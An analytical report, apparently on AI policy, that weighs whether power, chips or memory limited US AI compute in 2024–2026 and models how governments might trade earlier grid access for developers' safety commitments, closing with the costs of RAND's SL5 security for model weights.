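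Other companies had the same trouble. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that the hyperscalers could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Developers cared more about how soon a site could get power than about electricity prices or access to land. In Memphis, the wait for grid power was too long, so xAI rented portable gas generators. These cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant, a premium that a company still waiting for chips wouldn't pay.

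Prices also rose in PJM, the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. In the July 2024 auction, the price for most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. It then hit the price cap twice, at $329.17 in July 2025 and $333.44 in December 2025. Even so, PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress.

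The auctions show that power plants were scarce relative to PJM's forecast of demand. They don't show how long a particular data center had to wait for a connection, and the forecast may have been too high because many requests were duplicates. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) cites observers who blame flawed forecasts for a later rise in the region's wholesale prices. In Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, data center demand has also been strong, but prices rose much less.

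### Why a data center goes up faster than its connection

A developer controls most of the work on its own land. It can order equipment while crews are still pouring foundations, hire more workers and open one building at a time. A campus the size of Abilene takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A smaller one can be running in a year, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. People told xAI that its first Memphis cluster would take two years, but the company reportedly built it in 122 days.

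A grid connection depends on decisions and equipment that the developer doesn't control. The grid operator first studies how the project would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Operators usually take projects in the order they applied, so a project that is ready to build may have to wait for one that isn't. The delays affect power plants as well as data centers. Gillett notes that the median plant waited 55 months to connect in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005.

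Grid upgrades also need equipment that is slow to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. If the upgrade includes a new transmission line, permits can add many years. The think tank IFP cites ten-year delays for new lines and for connecting power plants, and concludes that on-site generation is the most practical option in the near term. But CSIS reported in March 2025 that the main gas turbine manufacturers had order backlogs stretching past 2028, so a gas plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030, even though building one can take as little as a year.

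| What a developer might wait for | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Memphis cluster | 122 days | Epoch AI |
| A large AI data center | 1 to 2 years | 404 Media; Epoch AI |
| A large power transformer | 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie |
| A gas plant ordered in early 2025 | 5 years or more | CSIS |
| Grid power in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
| A new transmission line | 10 years or more | IFP |

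Even a finished connection is useful only if there are enough power plants to supply it. US generating capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but CSIS points out that the capacity grid operators could count on at peak demand had not grown and may have shrunk.

Grid operators discount each type of plant by how likely it is to be available at peak demand. PJM counts 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity, 78% of a gas plant's, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 1.1 GW of gas (0.84 ÷ 0.78) or 6.5 GW of solar (0.84 ÷ 0.13). This caused little trouble for years because US electricity demand had hardly grown since 2007. When data centers arrived, the country had almost no spare capacity. New plants also had to replace retiring ones before they could serve new customers, so utilities that kept old coal plants open made it easier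 to supply AI.

Governments had more ways to help or hinder a developer in this phase, but authority was divided among many of them. A state commission regulates Dominion Energy, Northern Virginia's main utility, while a developer in Texas deals with ERCOT and Texas regulators. Memphis was unusual because its power comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the federal government owns. In November 2024 the TVA's board approved 150 MW for xAI, so a federal body directly granted a frontier developer the electricity it was short of. Elsewhere the authority to approve or refuse lay mostly with state and local governments, some of which have since made their own demands.

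### What the sources really disagree about

CNAS says that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI says that memory became the bottleneck in 2025. These claims answer different questions. CNAS is asking what limited the amount of compute that companies could run, and Epoch AI is asking which part limited the number of chips that manufacturers could make. In the terms of the minimum rule,

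chips = min(wafers, memory, packaging)

compute = min(chips, power, sites)

Memory can limit chip production in the same year that power limits compute. Suppose manufacturers can make enough wafers and packaging for 500 MW of chips but enough memory for only 400 MW. They can then produce 400 MW of chips, but if developers have only 300 MW of power, they can't run them all.

The two accounts still conflict somewhat. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% during 2025, and TSMC's most advanced lines filled up. But if most buyers had more chips than they could power, they should have cut their orders, and memory should have become easier to get. Some buyers may have stocked up ahead of their power supply, as Amazon did the next year. Others must have had enough power to keep buying.

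The evidence that power was the common limit throughout 2025 is also weaker than it looks. CNAS cites only the CSIS paper, which came out in early March 2025 and so can't be evidence about the rest of the year. By the fall, power and chips were probably about equally scarce across the industry, with Microsoft short of power and some of its rivals short of chips.

Analysts disagree about whether power is a hard limit. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues that power supply, rather than chip supply, now limits how fast new AI compute can come online. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter by Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI (listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*), argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This was a change of emphasis for Epoch AI, which in 2024 had forecast that power would be the first constraint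 on AI growth through 2030, followed by chip manufacturing.

The main argument for Epoch AI's later view is that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so, as Ostrovsky puts it, operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. If Abilene's owners spread its estimated $31.2 billion cost over five years, that comes to about $6.2 billion a year. A 1.2 GW campus running at full capacity uses about 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost $630 million at an assumed price of $60 each. If the price of electricity doubled, the total yearly cost would rise by only about 9%. The PJM auction prices would also add relatively little, about $14 per megawatt-hour for a data center running around the clock at the 2025 cap of $329 per megawatt per day.

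Developers willing to pay for power still have to find a supply. One option is on-site gas. Another is to use the grid's spare capacity, which exists outside the few hours of peak demand that operators build for. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%, or the equivalent of about 22 hours at full power. Long and Lee (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs article, put the spare capacity at 76 to 126 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy. Developers can also go where power is available sooner, because a data center for training models doesn't have to be near its users. CSIS notes that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data center capacity, had attracted multi-gigawatt projects.

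The turbine backlog is the best reply in support of CSIS. If manufacturers have sold all the turbines they can make until 2028, a developer that pays more may get one sooner, but only because another buyer gets one later. Paying more could then solve the problem for OpenAI or xAI but not for the industry as a whole.

Despite the backlog, Crusoe had 360 MW of generation finished at Abilene thirteen months after its first turbine order. The United States has also built gas plants on a much larger scale before, adding over 220 GW between 2001 and 2005. Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global reach a similar conclusion to Epoch AI's. They expect data centers to need more power than the grid can supply, but think developers will pay a premium for power from elsewhere.

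On this evidence, Epoch AI is right that power did not cap US AI development in 2025, though it seriously delayed many projects. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business professor at University College Dublin, told Live Science in *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the shortage had less to do with an absolute lack of electricity than with local bottlenecks, because large data centers were going up so quickly.

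A government that could connect a site to the grid years early had something valuable to offer developers in 2025, but they had other options. xAI could rent generators, and others could build gas plants or move to another state. A developer would accept safety terms in exchange for a faster connection only if the terms were less burdensome than the delay and extra expense of its best alternative.

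## The return of the chip shortage in 2026

In late 2025 developers still disagreed about whether chips or power was the bigger problem. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI and xAI were both blaming chips, and the factories that make them had no spare capacity. Evidence of the shortage became more mixed in November, when rents for some of Nvidia's newest chips fell while rents for others were still far above their summer level.

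### When developers began to blame chips

In the executives' statements that CNAS collected, all five in which a developer names chips or memory come from 2026. In October and November 2025, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI complained about a lack of compute or capacity without saying which input was short. On January 6, 2026, Elon Musk, speaking for xAI, saw two choices: "Hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory). Altman named chips in February. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that the bottleneck was memory and that in the past it had been power.

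TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, made the most direct comparison on January 15, when he told investors that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". His customers had asked him to solve the silicon shortage before worrying about anything else. That day TSMC also announced about $56 billion of capital spending for 2026, which makes his statement more believable because he has admitted to being very nervous about whether AI demand is real.

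But Wei sees the market mostly through companies that design chips and sell them on. Nvidia can sell a rack to a buyer that doesn't yet have power for it, as Amazon's warehouses show. TSMC's order book is therefore good evidence that companies wanted more chips than it could make, but weaker evidence that they could have run more chips that quarter.

### Wafers and memory

Much of the wafer shortage is in TSMC's 3-nanometer process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones and PCs used to take most of that output. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their main AI chips to the process at about the same time, along with many of the ordinary processors and networking chips that go in the same racks.

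If AI's share of TSMC's wafers rose from 60% to 86%, AI would get about 43% more wafers from the same factories, plus those from any capacity TSMC adds. Taking every remaining wafer from other customers would then add only another 16%. CNAS estimates that AI compute production is growing more than threefold a year, so AI companies can't sustain that pace for long by outbidding phone makers.

Weak phone sales would not ease the shortage much either. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. JPMorgan expected the industry to ship 16.3 million AI chips that year, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The extra Rubins would add about 4% to that number, though somewhat more to total compute because Rubin is Nvidia's newest design. They would also need memory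 and packaging.

Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and were refused. Customers have booked TSMC's next process, 2-nanometer, through 2028, along with all of a planned Arizona factory that isn't yet under construction.

Memory is just as scarce. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so each extra bit of HBM displaces about three bits of memory for phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Because HBM needs more wafer capacity, though, the same wafers could meet only about a quarter of that demand. They forecast a fall of 10–15%, which would free about half as much.

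Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch to HBM, because ordinary memory is now so expensive that it is about as profitable as HBM at contracted prices, and sometimes more so. AI chip designers would probably have to pay more than those prices to get extra supply. CNAS notes that some buyers can still get more memory by outbidding others, but that long contracts often reserve the capacity, leaving none to buy at any price. In response to the shortage, Meta plans to keep some of its older data centers running longer. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

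Packaging was the bottleneck in 2023, but that shortage has eased. TSMC has little reason to add packaging lines when it lacks the wafers to fill them, and chip designers can send some of the work to other companies, including Amkor and Intel.

### Why new clean rooms take years

TSMC and the memory makers can't fix the shortage just by buying more machines, because they have nowhere to put them. Chipmaking machines have to stand in a clean room, a sealed space with filtered air, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. A company has to finish the building before it can install the machines and raise output, which is the main reason a new factory takes two to four years.

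TSMC and the main memory makers were also late to expand. They spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. TSMC didn't beat its earlier spending record until 2025. Factories started that year will open between 2027 and 2029 if they follow the usual schedule.

TSMC and the memory makers had good reason to be cautious about building more factories, because they would be left with empty ones if AI companies stopped ordering. Memory makers have repeatedly started building factories during a shortage and opened them in a glut. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three.

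In the meantime, TSMC can increase output slightly with its existing factories, for instance by moving some production steps to those with spare capacity. In April 2026, Wei did not expect supply to meet demand before 2027. Chiam and colleagues were more pessimistic in March, expecting TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years.

### Where power was still the limit

Around August 2026, Amazon was short of electricity for its Nvidia racks at some sites. Five months earlier, OpenAI had named memory as its bottleneck. The two companies had probably reserved different inputs in earlier years.

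The tightest limit also depends on location. CNAS points out that analysts who call chips the tightest limit are already counting data centers in allied countries. If the United States restricted exports to those countries, the supply of powered data centers could become the limit again. So chips may have limited how much compute American companies could run worldwide, even while power limited how much they could run in the United States.

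The answer also depends on how far ahead a developer is planning. JPMorgan forecasts that AI chip shipments will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If each chip shipped in 2027 needs 1.5 kilowatts with everything included (half the Abilene figure, because shipments include many smaller chips), that year's chips would need 35 GW. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 need 30 GW. Companies would free some power by retiring old chips, but they would still have to find a huge amount of new capacity in a single year. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from early December, warns that future chip supply could exceed what data centers can deploy.

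A developer planning for 2027 might therefore worry more about electricity than chips, even if it can't get enough chips today. The bigger concern for 2029 could change again, depending on how many chip factories and power plants companies start building now.

Renters also pay a premium for compute that is available soon and without a long commitment. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from company disclosures that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, two to four times the $9.7 million to $18.7 million from five-year contracts. Some of that gap is the cost of flexibility, and some reflects lenders' preference for long contracts. But it also fits a market in which buyers and sellers expect compute to be cheaper in a few years.

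### Rents in November and December 2026

In late November, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year and cited analysts who thought tighter credit might explain the increase. Phillips (2026), also writing in late November, found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents had risen during 2026 while developers were charging their customers much less per token, the unit of text in which they bill for AI.

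Sellers in the other market could not find buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who suspected that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed.

Most of the underlying data come from a few firms that track chip rents, mainly SemiAnalysis and Ornn. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，"大空头"伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) repeats The Information's figures, and 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次"环比下跌"，需求崩了吗？* (2026) repeats SemiAnalysis's. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers a single week in which rents for two similar chips moved in opposite directions.

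| Rent | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Year to late November | Nearly +60% | 星島日報 |
| B200, hourly (Ornn) | Three months to early December | +40% | 中财网 |
| B200, on demand (Ornn) | November 8–24 | −8.8% | 财联社 |
| B200 | Week to November 28 | +4.7% | EconoTimes |
| B300 | Week to November 28 | −5.7% | EconoTimes |
| B300 (Ornn) | Mid-October to late November | −24% | Parekh |
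| B300 and GB300 contracts (SemiAnalysis) | November | −10% | 华尔街见闻 |
| Multi-year contracts for some advanced chips | A few weeks | −30% to −40% | 财联社 |

Many of these figures are compatible because they cover different periods. Ornn's price for renting a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, despite a dip in November. In early December, the price was far higher than in September but lower than it had been a month earlier.

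It's fairly clear that rents on longer contracts fell, but harder to tell by how much. SemiAnalysis reported that rents on B300 and GB300 contracts fell by 10% in November, while The Information reported that multi-year rents for some advanced chips fell by three or four times as much. Eugene Cheah, who runs the startup Featherless AI, said he had been offered three-to-five-year contracts 20% below October's average. These sources may be describing different chips and contract lengths.

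The rise in H100 rental prices since late 2025 is better evidence of a shortage than the comparison with earlier years. In SemiAnalysis's price history, the midpoint for a one-year H100 contract was about $2.40 an hour in April 2026, well above the $1.70 of the previous October but about a fifth below the level in the first half of 2023. CNAS, however, wrote in May that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years before.

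### Small clusters and large ones

Cluster size explains part of the conflict. SpaceX, which now runs Grok, the AI model that xAI developed, also rents chips to Anthropic and Google. In November it cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour per GPU to $10–12. According to Parekh, its biggest customers were already paying about that much, so the cut mainly removed the premium on small clusters.

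Musk said that rental prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but still rising for large clusters with fast connections (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out GPUs. But he also announced that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run Grok, so that it could use its own Colossus 2 data center entirely for training. SpaceX would have little reason to hurry if it expected a glut. Musk would only consider chips that were already switched on, so his offer shows a shortage of running compute but not whether chips or power caused it.

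Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX is weaker evidence of a glut than it seems, because the H200 is an older chip and Anthropic may have found something better. SpaceX is offering the chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

SemiAnalysis plausibly attributes the fall in rents to several large blocks of capacity coming onto the market together. For most of 2026, short leases had been scarce and expensive because nearly all new chips went into five-year contracts. An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is bringing over 600 MW online, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 GW and plans to rent some of it out on short terms. A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027.

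If this is right, small AI companies got access to chips they couldn't get before, without TSMC making any more wafers. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. Those guarantees should make short leases easier to finance.

Some reports use credit to explain rising chip rents, and others use it to explain falling ones. Tight credit alone isn't enough to predict which way rents will move, because it limits how many chips rental companies can buy but also leaves startups with less money to rent them.

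财联社 also lists slow data center construction among the causes of the fall. That could explain unsold servers, since buyers can't use them without a finished hall. It can't easily explain lower rents for chips that are already running, because a shortage of halls should raise those rents. For them to fall, more running capacity must have come onto the market or renters must have wanted less. Some evidence suggests that renters wanted less. Phillips reports that businesses are using more AI but that their spending on it is growing much more slowly, because prices per token have dropped.

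### How much the rule on Chinese renters mattered

A US rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule left about 300 MW of compute in need of new tenants. That would be around 100,000 chips at Abilene's 3 kilowatts per chip, enough to affect prices when few short leases were available.

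The rule probably didn't start the decline, though. Ornn's B300 price had been falling since mid-October and its B200 and H200 prices since early November. Some landlords may have seen the rule coming, but Nvidia's program alone is adding twice as much capacity. The rule was probably one of several causes, and it seems to have been a one-time shock to the on-demand market.

American developers may still benefit from the freed capacity. If they rent it where it is, they get chips and power together. If the owners ship the chips to the United States instead, someone has to find power for them there. In both cases the developer negotiates with the owner, and the US government has no obvious point at which to ask the developer for a safety commitment.

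### Whom the shortage gives leverage over

CNAS concludes that chip scarcity gives the United States "greater leverage" to ensure that chips go to the most valuable uses. It doesn't specify whom the United States would have leverage over. It recommends funding computing for academic researchers, refusing chips to China, exporting them to allies, stopping smuggling and coordinating supply chains with friendly governments. None of these recommendations involves asking an American developer for a safety commitment.

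The claim is strongest for foreign buyers. When chips are scarce, a foreign company that can't get an American license has trouble finding a substitute, and a refusal does less harm to the United States because Nvidia can sell to someone else. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of H200s to China, Nvidia switched TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI and Google had already ordered.

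The same example shows why a shortage gives Washington less leverage over Nvidia. A company has less need of a license to sell chips abroad when it can sell all of them at home. According to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia indicated in August that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in the following year. Nvidia benefits when customers believe this, but if it's even roughly true, the company could lose some foreign sales without much harm. Scarcity also makes the United States more dependent on TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, which gives Taiwan and South Korea some leverage over Washington.

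CNAS's claim is hardest to support for American developers that build at home, because they don't need an export license and the government doesn't decide who gets chips. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among customers competing for wafers. Refusing chips to China may leave more for Americans, but developers benefit from that whatever they promise the government. To get commitments in return, the government would need to be able to choose which developers get the extra chips.

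Washington has some leverage over American developers that want to build abroad. CNAS notes that most chip exports involve American companies building data centers in other countries, and many of those shipments need a license. Suppose a developer has enough chips to use 500 MW, but only 300 MW of power in the United States and a foreign site that could run the other 200 MW. If Washington refused the license, the developer would lose 200 MW of compute, so it might accept safety terms to get one. But if it had enough power at home for all its chips, it could run them there and would lose no compute. An export license therefore gives Washington the most leverage over an American developer when power at home is scarce, rather than when chips are.

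## What earlier access is worth and how much can be asked for it

A developer will accept a safety commitment in return for chips, power or a site if the commitment costs it less than it gains over its best alternative. In symbols, the developer agrees when

c < V − A

where c is what the commitment costs the developer, V is what the project is worth with the government's help, and A is what it is worth with the best alternative. Suppose a data center would be worth $10 billion with an early grid connection and $9.6 billion with on-site gas. A commitment that costs $500 million is small next to the project, but the developer would turn it down, because the early connection gains it only $400 million.

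The commitment must also be worth more to the government than whatever it gives up by granting access, such as the goodwill of another customer who loses a place in the queue.

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A party is more dependent the more it wants what the other has, and the harder or more expensive that is to get elsewhere. By this definition, a government loses some of its leverage over a developer when the developer orders its own turbines. Emerson also noted that the weaker side can form a coalition to take away the stronger side's alternatives. A small town dealing with a large developer is usually the weaker side, but it could ask for more if neighboring towns agreed to ask for the same.

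### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates the cost of delay in dollars using a financial model of a hypothetical 100 MW data center. The model subtracts the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from revenue over twelve years. It then adds a value for the site at the end of that period, equal to eight times its average yearly operating profit. Future money is discounted at about 6% a year after inflation.

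For revenue, they assume that the owner initially rents out Nvidia GB200 chips at $10 an hour and that customers use 70% of the available hours. The rent then falls each year as it has for earlier chips, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. They average the case where the owner waits for the grid and the case where it runs small gas turbines until the grid connection arrives. On these assumptions, a US data center is worth roughly $10 billion.

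The Carnegie Endowment model gives these losses for a US site:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million (roughly $550 million in the text) |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity 25% more expensive | $110 million |
| Electricity 50% more expensive | $221 million |
| Electricity twice as expensive | $441 million |
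| No state tax breaks | $338 million |

A year's delay costs almost exactly what the discount rate alone would produce. At 6%, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million. In the model, therefore, the delay only postpones the data center's revenue and the owner's payments for chips by a year.

That probably understates the loss for a frontier developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that extra compute lets a developer build better AI models, which bring in customers and help it build the next generation. A developer that falls a year behind a rival may never win those customers back. But their description of the model includes no separate item for this loss.

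The revenue assumptions, by contrast, make the estimate look too high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the site to earn nearly $200 million a month at first, or about $24 million a year per megawatt, while CoreWeave's five-year contracts bring in at most $18.7 million. A value of $10 billion after costs also looks high given that Abilene cost about $2.6 billion per 100 MW to build.

A 5% change in revenue changes the data center's value by about 8.5%, so small errors in the revenue estimate matter. If revenue were 10% lower, the data center would be worth about $8.3 billion and a year's delay would cost about $450 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates, and they trust the general pattern more than any single figure.

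The estimates for shorter delays also call for some caution, because the model discounts cash year by year, and a delay that pushes a chip purchase into the next year can change the result abruptly. A six-month delay costs 65% as much as a one-year delay. If the cost rose evenly with the length of the delay, a three-month delay would cost $136 million instead of $178 million.

All of these figures assume that the developer has chips to install.

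### A grid connection against on-site power

Suppose a government can connect a finished 100 MW site today, while the ordinary queue would take another year. If the developer's only alternative were to wait, it would lose $550 million, so an immediate connection would be worth that much to it.

Now suppose the developer could have an on-site plant running in three months, with power that costs 50% more than the grid's. It would lose $178 million from the delay and $221 million from the more expensive power, or $399 million in total. This is less than the $550 million it would lose by waiting, so it would build the plant, and an immediate connection would be worth only $399 million to it.

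If on-site power cost twice as much as grid power, the developer would lose $178 million + $441 million = $619 million by building the plant. It would do better to wait, so the connection would again be worth $550 million. Waiting becomes the better choice once on-site power costs about 84% more than grid power.

| On-site option | Loss from delay | Extra cost of power | Total | What an immediate connection is worth |
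|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $550 million |
| In 3 months, 25% more expensive | $178 million | $110 million | $288 million | $288 million |
| In 3 months, 50% more expensive | $178 million | $221 million | $399 million | $399 million |
| In 3 months, twice as expensive | $178 million | $441 million | $619 million | $550 million |
| In 6 months, 50% more expensive | $353 million | $221 million | $574 million | $550 million |

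Simply adding the two losses together is slightly inaccurate, because when a site opens three months late, its power bills also start three months late.

A larger problem is that the electricity figures seem to be for a price rise that lasts the life of the site, whereas most developers use on-site gas only until they get a grid connection. In the model's separate figures for that case, doubling the price of the turbines adds $168 million and doubling the price of gas adds $20 million, which implies that a temporary plant costs about $188 million. With a three-month delay, the developer would lose at most $366 million. It would lose less if it could sell the turbines afterward, and it would save on grid power in the meantime. So $399 million is a reasonable figure for this example, though perhaps a little high.

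Few developers could have a plant running in three months unless they had ordered the turbines long before. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that **time to power**, the time from a project's approval to running chips, is about 18 months in the United States with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection. Ordering turbines early therefore also strengthens a developer's position in any later negotiation. In the example, this reduces what a government could ask for by about $150 million.

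### From 100 MW to a gigawatt

Frontier developers build much larger sites than this. Multiplying by ten suggests that a year's delay would cost a 1 GW campus $5.5 billion, and that an immediate connection would be worth about $4 billion to a developer with the same on-site option. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the finances of a 1 GW site are similar, because most costs rise in proportion to computing capacity.

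But a campus that large opens in stages, and early power is no use to unfinished buildings. Suppose half is ready today and the other half will be ready in six months, but the grid connection is a year away. The first half loses a year and the second loses six months, so the delay costs about $4.5 billion. A developer that fills a gigawatt would probably also have to rent much of it out on long contracts, at well below $10 an hour.

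On the other hand, on-site gas is harder at this scale. Contractors have little experience with gigawatt plants, and such plants are difficult to make reliable enough. If the on-site option is worse, the grid connection is worth more. These uncertainties are large enough that a government shouldn't negotiate over a gigawatt campus using a number from a 100 MW model.

The developer may also receive only part of the gain. The model is of a hyperscaler that pays for its own data center. At Abilene, an early connection would benefit Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI, but OpenAI alone would bear the cost of a promise about its models. OpenAI might refuse a commitment that costs less than the total gain unless the other two shared their gains with it, for instance through lower rent.

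### How the two sides might split the gain

The gain of $399 million is the most a government could ask for, and it would probably get less. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) measured each side's gain relative to what it would have without a deal. He showed that a few assumptions lead to a single deal, the one that maximizes the product of the two gains. He assumed that the two sides never settle for a deal when another would be better for both, that two sides in identical positions do equally well, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

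When the two sides can pay each other in money, Nash's solution gives them equal profits. Suppose every dollar the developer spends on a commitment is worth a dollar to the government, and granting access costs the government nothing. The product of the gains is then

(399 − c) × c

in millions of dollars, which is largest when c is about $200 million, half of the total.

Unlike money, a safety commitment can cost the developer little and be worth a great deal to the public. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can ask for either outside tests, which would cost the developer $50 million and be worth $300 million to the public, or a more secure building, which would cost $250 million and be worth $450 million. The product of the two sides' gains is (399 − 50) × 300 = 104,700 for the tests and (399 − 250) × 450 = 67,050 for the building. Nash's solution is therefore the tests,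 even though the government would prefer the building.

Equal shares are a starting point rather than a forecast. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different solution from different assumptions. Nash also assumed that both sides are equally skilled and know exactly what the other wants. But a developer usually knows far more about its turbine orders and other sites than a government does. If the government thinks the gain is equally likely to be $399 million or $200 million, it could ask for nearly $399 million and lose the deal half the time, but on average it would get about as much by asking for just under $200 million.

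The calculation above measures the developer's gain relative to its option of generating gas power on site. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested a rival prediction, that an alternative affects the deal only if a bargainer would really leave to take it, and the results largely supported it. Under that approach, the two sides start by splitting the full $550 million that the developer would lose by waiting, so the government asks for $275 million. The developer would leave only if the government asked for more than $399 million, so its on-site option doesn't lower the price. If on-site power cost only $150 million, the developer would leave rather than pay $275 million, and the government could get no more than $150 million.

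A government can do better when two developers want the same power. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, models a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. The standard prediction is that the buyer who values the good more gets it and pays either half of its own value or the full value of the other buyer, whichever is larger. If a connection is worth $399 million to one developer and $250 million to another, the first would pay $250 million instead of about $200 million, half of its own value. But Abreu and Manea show that the price could end up anywhere between half of the higher value and all of it, and that the parties may waste time before they agree.

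### When a refusal is credible

A developer has little reason to make concessions for access it expects to get anyway. A government can credibly refuse only if it can bear its own loss when the deal falls through, and that loss depends partly on where the developer would go. A county loses little by refusing if the developer would put a gas plant on the same land, because the county still gets the jobs and tax revenue, but it loses the whole project if the developer would move to another state.

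The US government faces the same problem with other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries for the value of a new data center, behind the United Arab Emirates. One more year of delay would move it to fifth, behind Finland, India and Canada as well. The ranking doesn't account for the war with Iran, which makes the Emirates a riskier alternative. Still, a federal threat to hold up many projects would send some of them abroad, where Washington would have less control over them.

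The economist Rasmusen argues that the side with the bigger share of a deal loses more if talks break down, so it has less reason to bargain hard. A town that expects one data center to become its largest taxpayer will find it harder to refuse that project than a grid operator with a long line of customers will find it to refuse one of them.

A government can usually refuse to speed up a developer's access more easily than it can take access away, because the developer keeps its place in the ordinary queue and the government doesn't have to cancel anything. The threat to refuse still fails if officials badly want the data center to open early for their own reasons, such as competition with China. A published rule that applies to every applicant can help, because an official who makes one exception will then face requests from all the others. The rule must also stay within what the law lets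 the government ask.

Many states already give developers tax breaks of similar value and may get no safety commitment in return. In the Carnegie model, the typical state package is worth $338 million to the site, or 85% of what the immediate connection is worth in the example.

### What strong security costs

In 2024 RAND, a research organization, warned that protecting model weights well enough would take much more investment than developers seemed likely to make. RAND's highest security level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to stop a determined attack by the most capable states.

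SL5 requires major changes to buildings and staffing as well as better software. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a network with no outside connections and buildings shielded to stop radio signals from leaking out. Staff would go through five levels of vetting, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. The model weights would stay in isolated enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

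Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't give their size or the share spent on security. An ordinary 1.2 GW campus such as Abilene costs about $31 billion, so most of Nevo's figure could be for the data center itself. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a developer would pay to secure a site.

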